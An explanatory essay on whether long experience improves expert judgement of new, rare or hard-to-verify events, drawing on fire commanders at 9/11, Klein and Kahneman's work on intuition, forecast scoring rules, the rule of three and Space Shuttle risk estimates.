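# Does experience in a field improve judgement of unprecedented, rare or hard-to-test events?

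## What is being asked, and how could anyone tell?

Expert judgement means asking people with long practice in a field to estimate what is true, or what will happen, when data alone cannot settle the matter. Hospitals, fire services, investors and governments rely on it. Most research on it concerns familiar tasks, such as naming a disease or choosing a chess move. It is much less clear whether long practice helps people judge events that are new to their field, that happen very rarely, or whose outcome nobody checks.

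Researchers long disagreed about experts in general. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a survey of the literature, describes a sceptical camp that grew out of laboratory work on errors of judgement, and a more admiring one, around the psychologist Gary Klein, that drew on studies of people such as firefighters. According to the survey, the two sides have converged since the 1990s on the view that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions, chiefly a predictable task and quick, clear feedback. New and rare events usually don't meet these conditions well.

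The senior chiefs of the New York City Fire Department faced such an event on 11 September 2001, after hijackers flew an airliner into the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Much of what the chiefs decided was sound. They saw that several floors of about an acre each were burning, concluded that they could not put the fire out, and turned the operation into a rescue. By about 8:57 they had also asked for the South Tower to be evacuated, because they judged that the impact had made the whole complex unsafe. The second plane hit that tower six minutes later.

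The fire chiefs were wrong about whether the towers would stand. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, concluded that to its knowledge none of the chiefs present thought a total collapse was possible. One feared that upper floors might begin to fall in a few hours. *World Trade Center Disaster*, an account in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, reports that some chiefs did warn of collapse, but most of the talk was of a partial one. At about 9:57 a paramedic told the Chief of Department that an engineer nearby had just said the towers were in imminent danger of total collapse. The South Tower fell at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:29. McKinsey's review for the department noted that no such building had ever collapsed from explosion and fire before.

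This may have been a failure of experience, but the chiefs also lacked information. One of them told the Commission that people watching television knew more about the upper floors than the commanders in the lobby did. Nobody recorded what recruits or engineers would have predicted from the same lobby. Without such a comparison, a single event cannot show whether thirty years of fighting fires helped the chiefs, misled them or made no difference.

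### Experience, expertise and credentials

Experience here means time spent or cases handled in a field, whether or not performance improved. Expertise means performance that is measurably and repeatedly better than other people's. A credential is a diploma, rank or reputation, which a person may have with or without experience or expertise.

Larrick and Feiler base their definition of expertise on superior performance that a person can reproduce, because luck affects almost any outcome and a short run of successes proves little. An astrologer, in their example, can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars while none of the predictions match reality. Years of experience and diplomas do not distinguish good performers from bad ones either. In early studies, practising clinical psychologists made no better diagnoses than psychology students. Meteorologists, however, did very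 well. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

Expertise is also specific to a task. Fire commissioner Thomas Von Essen told the 9/11 Commission that in 30 years as a firefighter he had never witnessed such destruction. Those years may well have made him an expert on ordinary fires, but they could not have given him a record of predicting how skyscrapers behave after airliners hit them, because nobody had one.

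### Unprecedented, rare, or hard to check

Events can be hard to predict for different reasons. An *unprecedented event* is of a kind that has not happened before in the field. There are no past cases to recognise or count, so anyone judging it has to reason from causes or analogies. A *rare event* has happened, but in only a small share of cases or years. Seismologists have records of many large earthquakes, yet in the days before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, the estimated probability of a shock above magnitude 5.5 in the area was only about one in a thousand. Past cases of a rare event supply a base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the group of cases to which the present one belongs, but any one person will see few examples or none.

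Other events can be very common but hard to test, because their outcomes are slow to appear, hidden or open to dispute. A clinical psychologist may diagnose the same disorder every week and never learn for certain whether a given patient had it. Managers find out how the people they hired turned out but hear nothing more of those they rejected, an example of selective feedback.

Someone may cope with one of these difficulties and fail at another. An engineer can reason well about a structure that nobody has built before, because the physics is familiar, and still misjudge how often a routine part breaks. The psychologist deals with nothing new or rare, but may go a whole career without improving. The difficulties also combine. A forecast of a new kind of catastrophe decades from now concerns an unprecedented event and cannot be checked during the forecaster's working life. The collapse of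 the towers was also unprecedented, but everyone knew the outcome within two hours.

### What "better" means

A person's probability estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance, about 20% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

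*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary papal election to show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. One of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the Church and gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred succeeds. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the "10%" candidates succeeded and none of the others did, but anyone wanting to know who the next pope will be would prefer the second forecast.

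Knowledge can also improve without calibration improving. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology professionals and undergraduates answered questions about the industry with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth and their ranges were narrower, but both groups' ranges contained the truth less than half the time.

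Medical researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, also known as the C-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who suffered the event received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, classes 0.7 as acceptable, 0.8 as excellent and 0.9 as outstanding. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a surgeon who gave 90% to the one patient who suffered the event and 80% to everyone else would get a perfect 1.

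The *Brier score* measures both qualities. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect and lower is better; someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice today's.

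The score breaks down into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty equals *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Resolution is the amount subtracted for discrimination. In a worked example by Stephan Kolassa, 30 of 64 forecast events happened, so uncertainty is 0.249. Calibration error adds 0.012 and resolution subtracts 0.061, giving a score of 0.199 (the rounded terms sum to 0.200).

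Scores for forecasts of rare events are very small. Suppose the event happens in one of 100 cases. Someone who always says 0% is wrong once, by the maximum, and scores 1/100, or 0.010. Someone who always says 10% does worse, scoring 0.018. That is 0.81 for the case that happened plus 99 penalties of 0.01 each, divided by 100. A forecaster who gives 30% to the case that happened and 2% to each of the rest does better than both, scoring about 0.005. The table adds a forecaster who always gives the 1% base rate, and shows what the same forecasts would have scored if events had gone differently.

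| Forecast | Event strikes the suspected case | Event strikes another case | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 |
| 1% for all | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 10% for all | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
| 30% for one, 2% for the rest | 0.0053 | 0.0109 | 0.0013 |

The suspicious forecaster ranks first in one column and third in the other two, although the forecasts are identical in all three, so a single case decides the ranking. True insight wouldn't prevent this. If 30% were exactly the right figure, the suspected case would still escape the event seven times in ten, and the forecaster with the most insight would then usually rank behind the one who said "never".

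Adding more cases makes it easier to tell which forecaster is better, but only slowly. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters over 10,000 cells of a map. One gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives a third of that. The first forecaster expects earthquakes in 10 cells, but any result from 2 to 12 is not enough evidence to prefer either. Even if the first forecaster is exactly right, the test will clearly favour them only about one time in five.

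Researchers also dispute whether the Brier score suits rare events. Serafini and colleagues show that, for an event with less than an even chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this reason enough to abandon it, because if something happens one time in ten, a forecast of 25% is a decent attempt and a forecast of 0% is a disaster, yet the Brier score ranks the 0% ahead. The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. In the first column of the table, the logarithmic score would move "0% for all" from third place to last. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on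 the use, and that the harsher score may be right for public alarms, where false certainty can lead to deaths. That seems correct, and it means that whether one group appears to have foreseen rare events better than another can depend on the scoring rule.

Average scores over mixed questions can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and guesses on the rest averages about 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the even-odds questions does better, averaging about 0.10. Success in a general forecasting contest therefore gives little evidence of skill with rare events.

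### Better than whom?

A score means little without a comparison, and each comparison answers a different question. Comparing experienced people with *novices* shows what experience adds, provided that the task resembles the job. In *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) gave the same four forecasting tasks to qualified finance professionals and university students. The two groups did about equally well on the artificial tasks, the students did better at forecasting historical price series, and the professionals did better on the field task. A researcher who had run only one type of task could therefore have concluded that experience helped, hurt or made no difference.

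*Informed outsiders* are people who reason well and have read up on the subject but have not worked in it. If they predict as well as specialists, then what the specialists know beyond the public record is not improving their predictions. A *simple benchmark* is a mechanical forecast, such as "no change", "the trend continues" or the base rate, used to test whether human judgement adds anything. Brier recommended that forecasters with no skill predict the base rate. In his illustration, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

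An expert can pass one of these tests and fail another. A doctor who gives a 10% chance to a complication that affects one patient in a hundred will be more accurate than students who say 20%, but less accurate than someone who says 1% for every patient. Larrick and Feiler give the example of scouts for professional American football teams, who rate college players far better than novices could but do not consistently outperform one another.

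### Why veterans and juniors are hard to compare

Many studies of experience compare people with many years in a field to people with few, at a single point in time. A gap between the two groups can arise without anyone having learned anything.

Experienced people can outperform beginners even if nobody improves, because weak performers leave. More than three quarters of day traders on the Taiwan stock market between 1992 and 2006 quit within two years, and poor performers were more likely to quit, according to *Learning fast or slow*, a study of the market's complete transaction records. If half of all beginners are right 60% of the time and half 40%, nobody improves, and the weaker half quits, then beginners average 50% and veterans 60%. Larrick and Feiler point out the same problem with the well-known figure of 10,000 hours of practice for mastery. Researchers arrived at it by counting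 the hours of people who had already become masters, when those with less talent had mostly stopped.

Promotion can also make experience look more or less useful than it is. Departments choose their fire chiefs from a much larger number of firefighters, so chiefs might judge fires better than recruits simply because the department chose well. Where an organisation moves its best people into management, those still doing the original job after thirty years may be weaker than average.

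Older and younger doctors also learned different things at medical school, and they differ in several other ways. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a 2023 review, lists these: memory may decline with age, knowledge from training may fade, standards change after a doctor qualifies, doctors see more patients over time, and some specialise and lose broader skills. These factors are so closely correlated that researchers can seldom separate their effects. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* (2025) cites a US study in which patients of older doctors were more likely to die than patients of younger doctors at the same hospital, except when the doctor treated many patients. This could mean that ageing makes doctors worse, that older training does, or that treating enough patients keeps their skills up.

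Measuring each person's ability separately solves part of this problem. Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999) did so for brokerage analysts in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*. Analysts with more practice made more accurate forecasts, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting the particular company.

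## How does experience become good judgement, and what does it need?

Psychologists mostly explain the benefits of practice by its effect on memory, and the classic evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider them at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. Masters did better than novices when the position came from a real game but, as Larrick and Feiler report, no better when the pieces were placed at random. The masters' advantage came from knowing many familiar positions, which Chase and Simon estimated at 50,000 to 100,000, and the moves that suited them.

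Something similar seems to happen in other fields. A firefighter goes to many house fires and sees how each one develops. In time the firefighter comes to recognise a type of fire, with its usual layouts, smoke and response to water. At a new fire, a few cues, such as the colour of the smoke, bring to mind the type, an expectation of what will happen next and an action that normally works. The commander pictures that action at this fire, then orders it, adapts it or turns to the next most obvious one. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*.

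People who judge this way often cannot say how they do it. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Reading a list of the visible symptoms first made trainees more accurate, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking.

### What fire commanders told Klein

Klein's model came from interviews in a study for the US Army, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The interviewers talked to 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' service about 32 incidents, most of them challenging or unusual. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what he had seen, known and considered at every point where he could have done something else.

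At more than 80% of the 156 decision points, the commander recognised the situation as typical and responded in the typical way. Commanders showed any sign of comparing options at fewer than 12%, although the researchers had expected them to compare just two options when under time pressure. Many decisions took less than a minute, and the commanders often didn't feel that they had made a decision.

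Two of the incidents show what recognition can do when a case is not typical. In one, a commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". The researchers inferred that he sensed something was wrong because the combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water didn't match any fire he knew.

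The other incident lasted a week. An oil tank ruptured at a rural pumping station and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had little foam and no water. The chiefs of the small towns nearby had never seen anything like it, and the researchers judged them "reduced to the level of novices". The chiefs spent two days unsure what to do and took the third off to plan. The fire was new to them but not to the field, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what the situation required.

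These interviews have serious limits, most of which Klein and colleagues acknowledged. The officers were working from memory, and a few of the incidents were more than five years old. The researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and they did not formally check whether two people would code an incident the same way. They offered their model as a hypothesis. The interviews suggest how experienced commanders decide, but they can't show that experience makes the decisions better, because the researchers interviewed no novices and did not study whether the decisions were correct.

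In one rescue, recognition quickly gave a fire commander an idea that was good enough but not the best. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the supports of a road sign. In under a minute the commander considered a standard harness, a standard strap and a new way of using the strap, rejected each, and settled on a ladder belt, which nobody had used for this before. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

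Later researchers relied less on memory. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted commanders with head-mounted cameras at 33 incidents attended by six UK fire services. After sizing up the situation, commanders most often acted without first forming a plan, which fits Klein's model. But they showed little sign of thinking ahead about consequences, so the step in which a commander pictures an action before ordering it may be less common than it appeared from the interviews.

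### Valid cues and practice with feedback

Recognition is only useful if the patterns a person has learned are real. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist most associated with the sceptical view of experts, spent several years working out when that is the case. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements. The environment must contain valid cues, and the person must have had enough chance to learn them through prolonged practice with quick and clear feedback.

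A cue is valid if it has a stable relationship with what happens next. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could often tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock prices are different, because if public information could show that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

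Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because a skilled player can reliably identify good bets, even though many of them lose. People can also have long careers without learning the valid cues. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The building's collapse may well have had causes that an engineer could trace, but no firefighter had ever had a chance to learn the signs.

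James Shanteau, another psychologist, had reached a similar view earlier. In *Competence in experts* (1992) he argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different ones. Researchers interested in decisions studied people such as clinical psychologists, while those interested in thinking studied people such as physicists. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

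| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge people's behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
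| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Unprecedented events fall in the right-hand column of Shanteau's list almost by definition, since the task is unique. However, we can't tell from the list which features matter most, because they tend to occur together and Shanteau identified them by looking at professions whose record he already knew.

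Experts' advantage may also shrink when a task is very easy to structure. In an experiment described in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, experts used fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices and were more accurate. The researchers argue that the gap should be widest for problems with a moderate amount of structure. Presumably novices can follow the rules when a problem has a lot of structure, and even experts have little to go on when it has none.

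### Expertise in parts of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be expert on money owed to a company but much weaker at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

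Klein worried about people who do the same task throughout their careers and occasionally meet an unfamiliar situation, as the pumping-station chiefs did. Kahneman worried about people who apply their knowledge to a task it doesn't suit, such as an intelligence analyst who follows a conflict from week to week and is then asked where it will stand in ten years. In both cases the person keeps the same title and reputation, and it is hard for anyone, including the expert, to see the limits of the skill.

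### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied intuition, called learning environments *kind* if they give clear, prompt and accurate feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing, late or misleading. Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest environments to a video game, in which every mistake has an immediate and obvious result and the player can try again at once. Emergency doctors work in a much less kind environment. They see how a patient responds in the first hours but often not what happens later, and the patients who come back are not typical of those they treated.

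Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often thought he could tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and many of them fell ill. Each new case made him more confident in his judgement, when in fact he was spreading the disease. A novice who guessed at random and touched nobody would have done far less harm.

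Hogarth and two colleagues later distinguished the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned, in an abstract quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). Experience is reliable when the two settings match. This matters for new events because someone can spend thirty years learning the right lessons and then face a situation where they no longer hold, as the New York fire chiefs did on 11 September 2001.

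### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experience improving judgement. They forecast every day, have good cues, and know within 24 hours whether it rained. In Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's 1977 study, it rained 90% of the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%.

The usual contrast is with doctors diagnosing pneumonia. The book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, compares the two groups directly. Of the patients the doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% had it.

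The doctors' judgement was better than this comparison suggests. The comparison comes from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead followed physicians at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they gave more weight to symptoms that predicted it better and appeared to use base rates correctly. In the terms of the previous section, their calibration was very poor, but their discrimination may have been reasonable.

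The contrast also does not show that feedback alone explains the difference, because the doctors had weaker cues too. *Can history and exam alone reliably predict pneumonia?* tested statistical models that used only medical history and a physical examination, in patients of whom about 20% had pneumonia. Two models had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.69, both below the usual threshold for "acceptable". Cues this weak seldom justify being 90% sure, so a doctor who said 90% was overrating the evidence. Doctors also have a reason to overestimate the chance of pneumonia, since missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

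*Accuracy of practitioner estimates of probability of diagnosis before and after testing* (Morgan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American practitioners about four common situations, including possible pneumonia. The practitioners still often overestimated how likely disease was.

Comparing forecasts of hail with forecasts of rain is fairer, because the same people make both. These forecasters predict rain well, so their weaker record on hail can't be due to a lack of general ability, training or motivation. They may have had less practice with hail, or the cues for it may be weaker, but the comparison does not show which.

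### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think that experts often don't feel unsure when they leave the area of their skill. An intuitive answer comes to mind by itself, and the way it feels doesn't show whether it came from thousands of cases or from a mental shortcut.

They illustrate this with a student called Julie, who could read fluently at four and is about to graduate from university. Most people asked to guess her final grades immediately think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the sensible guess is much closer to the average. People have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and feel as though they have answered the hard one.

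Confidence also depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Several weak signs that agree, perhaps because they share a source, make a convincing story. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in each new case. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

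The same thing could easily happen with an unprecedented event. A person with no stored pattern for it thinks of the nearest familiar one, which may feel just as convincing as a correct match would.

Klein's experts seem less prone to this. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They add that experts can be good at noticing that a situation is abnormal, because that is a judgement about the outside world, but that people are generally poor at working out where their own hunches come from. The commander who evacuated the burning house had noticed something odd about the fire, but knowing whether to trust his first theory of where it was would have been a different skill.

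Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's chances to learn it. This seems right for the events considered here, though confidence can be informative elsewhere. When a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, that is excellent evidence of rain, but only because thousands of earlier forecasts have been checked.

### What the theory predicts for difficult events

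For *unprecedented events*, the theory predicts that veterans will do better than novices on the familiar parts of the problem. They should also notice sooner that something doesn't fit, provided it affects cues they know. A fire that is too hot and too quiet provides such cues, but damage hidden high inside a tower may not. Veterans should have little advantage in predicting how the event will end, because no one has had practice with the whole event, and the closest familiar case may mislead them.

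With *rare events*, the cues may be valid, but one person sees too few cases to learn them. Years in the job should matter less than whether the person has learned from other people's cases. Larrick and Feiler point out that societies learned which mushrooms are poisonous without every individual finding out, and that medical students learn treatments based on thousands of past studies before they see a patient. Rarity can also make the task harder. Kahneman and Klein class predicting loan defaults as a low-validity task because so few borrowers default, and they think algorithms should do it.

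When events are *hard to check*, people get plenty of practice but little to learn from. The theory predicts that over a career they will become faster, more fluent and more confident, but no more accurate than their training made them. If they get feedback on only some cases, or if their own actions influence the result, they may become less accurate.

### Is the theory circular?

The theory would explain nothing if experts' success were the only evidence of valid cues. No result could count against it, because success would be taken to show that the cues were valid and failure to show that they weren't.

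Kahneman and Klein sometimes come close to arguing in this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein infer from this consistent failure that the environment is at fault and the task is impossible. But the experts could also have had poor feedback or used their knowledge badly. Kahneman and Klein separately argue that history can depend on accidents as small as the sex of an embryo, but this is a thought experiment, not a measurement. They also think it "very likely" that burning buildings give early signs of collapse, again without measuring it.

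Researchers can answer this objection by measuring validity without consulting any expert's record. They collect past cases, write down the cues that were available at the time, and calculate how well the best statistical combination of those cues predicts the outcome. Larrick and Feiler call this quantity *R*e, following a tradition that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It is zero for a fair coin. The theory would be wrong if people with good feedback and years of practice did no better than novices in a field where *R*e is high.

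Experts' accuracy can understate how predictable outcomes are, because experts don't always make full use of the available information. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The scores therefore contained useful information that the clinicians partly lost by being inconsistent. Similarly, a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical prediction found that the mechanical method was better in 63, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

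This reply works well for familiar tasks but much less well for difficult events. *R*e covers only the cues that somebody thought to record, so a low figure may mean the researchers missed the important ones. More seriously, the calculation needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Rare events supply few such cases, hard-to-check events lack the outcomes, and unprecedented events have no cases. For an unprecedented event, people have to argue from its causes whether it gave valid warning signs. An engineer may be able to do this convincingly for a steel frame in a fire, but it is much harder for a war or a new technology.

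### Where Kahneman and Klein still disagree

Kahneman and Klein wrote that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures failing. But in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, they also disagreed on points directly relevant to judging new events.

Kahneman said he would be wary of experts' intuition except on things they had dealt with many times, and that he trusted it less than Klein did when problems were unique or nearly so. Klein accepted that major business decisions, such as whether to enter a new market, don't take place in high-validity environments. But he thought these decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, provided they then tested them, for example by imagining how each option could go wrong. Neither thought people should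 simply act on a gut feeling when they have time to examine it.

Klein and Kahneman disagreed about checklists for similar reasons. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. He thinks they help less in complex and ambiguous situations, because it takes expertise to see whether the condition for each step holds. Kahneman believes people need checklists most in uncertain situations. To limit overconfidence, he would use them to check the process of deciding, for example whether the information really comes from more than one source.

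Kahneman also advised people to gather the information before forming an intuition, because they give too much weight to an early number or impression. Klein replied that experienced people need a quick first impression to know which information is relevant, and that methods for avoiding errors can hinder insight. The pumping-station fire gives some support to both views. The chiefs' slow deliberation achieved little until the consultants arrived and saw what to do, but the consultants could do so only because the fire was familiar to them.

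## Why do rare events teach so little, even over a long career?

Most people who retire after a long career have never met the rarest events in their field. If an event has probability *p* of happening in any one year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

About 74% of people with 30-year careers never see an event that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The table shows the same calculation for other events.

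| Chance each year | Never seen in 30 years | Seen once | Seen more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| 5% | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Nobody can work out the true frequency of the 1% event from their own career. The observed rate is zero for someone who never saw it and 3.3%, more than three times too high, for someone who saw it once. Two equally experienced people may therefore disagree about a danger just because one of them was unlucky.

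Learning the warning signs takes even more cases, because a person has to see the event several times and also see the same signs appear without the event following. Only about 4% of careers include the 1% event at least twice.

Handling many cases a year helps, but less than one might expect. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) quotes official figures showing that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who vaccinated 500 children a year for 30 years would still have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing one.

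Colleagues can pool what they have seen, and a thousand doctors together will see many vaccine reactions. Pooling helps little with events that affect everyone at once. A hundred bankers who worked through the same 30 years have seen the same few financial crises, so their combined experience covers about 30 years of crises, not 3,000.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose *n* attempts have produced no failures. To find how high the failure rate *p* could still be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which *n* attempts without a failure would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*.

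James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. They recommend it for runs of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 3%, but cannot rule out 2%.

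The rule of three can give an upper limit far above any sensible estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's. The limit would fall to the old agent's rate only after about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

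Winkler and colleagues object that this ignores everything doctors knew before the first patient. They prefer to start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses earlier knowledge, and update it with the new cases. In their example, the prior has an average of 0.15%, which is the old agent's risk, and puts a 95% chance on the new agent's risk being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%.

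With so little data, a doctor's conclusion depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. Two doctors who have seen the same 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction, can reasonably reach different conclusions. If one has better judgement, it must come from knowledge of related drugs or of how the reaction occurs.

A clean record can also mislead people when the first exception occurs. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000. When the researchers combined the record with what medical experts knew about the test, they put the chance that she had the disorder at about 5%. Anyone who took the record to mean that the test never gave false alarms would have been certain that she was ill.

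### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as 1 in 8 flights. The rule slightly overestimates the limit for so few flights, and the exact figure is 11.7%, or about 1 in 8.5.

NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described these estimates in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

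| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 5.4 |
| 1 in 8.5 | 5% | 16 |

The 24 safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate of the risk as under the engineers', so they gave almost no reason to prefer either estimate. The single loss that followed was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

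The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 flight in 68. The chance of two or more losses was about one in a million on management's estimate and 39% on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The record doesn't show that the engineers were exactly right, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20, and NASA redesigned the boosters after the first loss.

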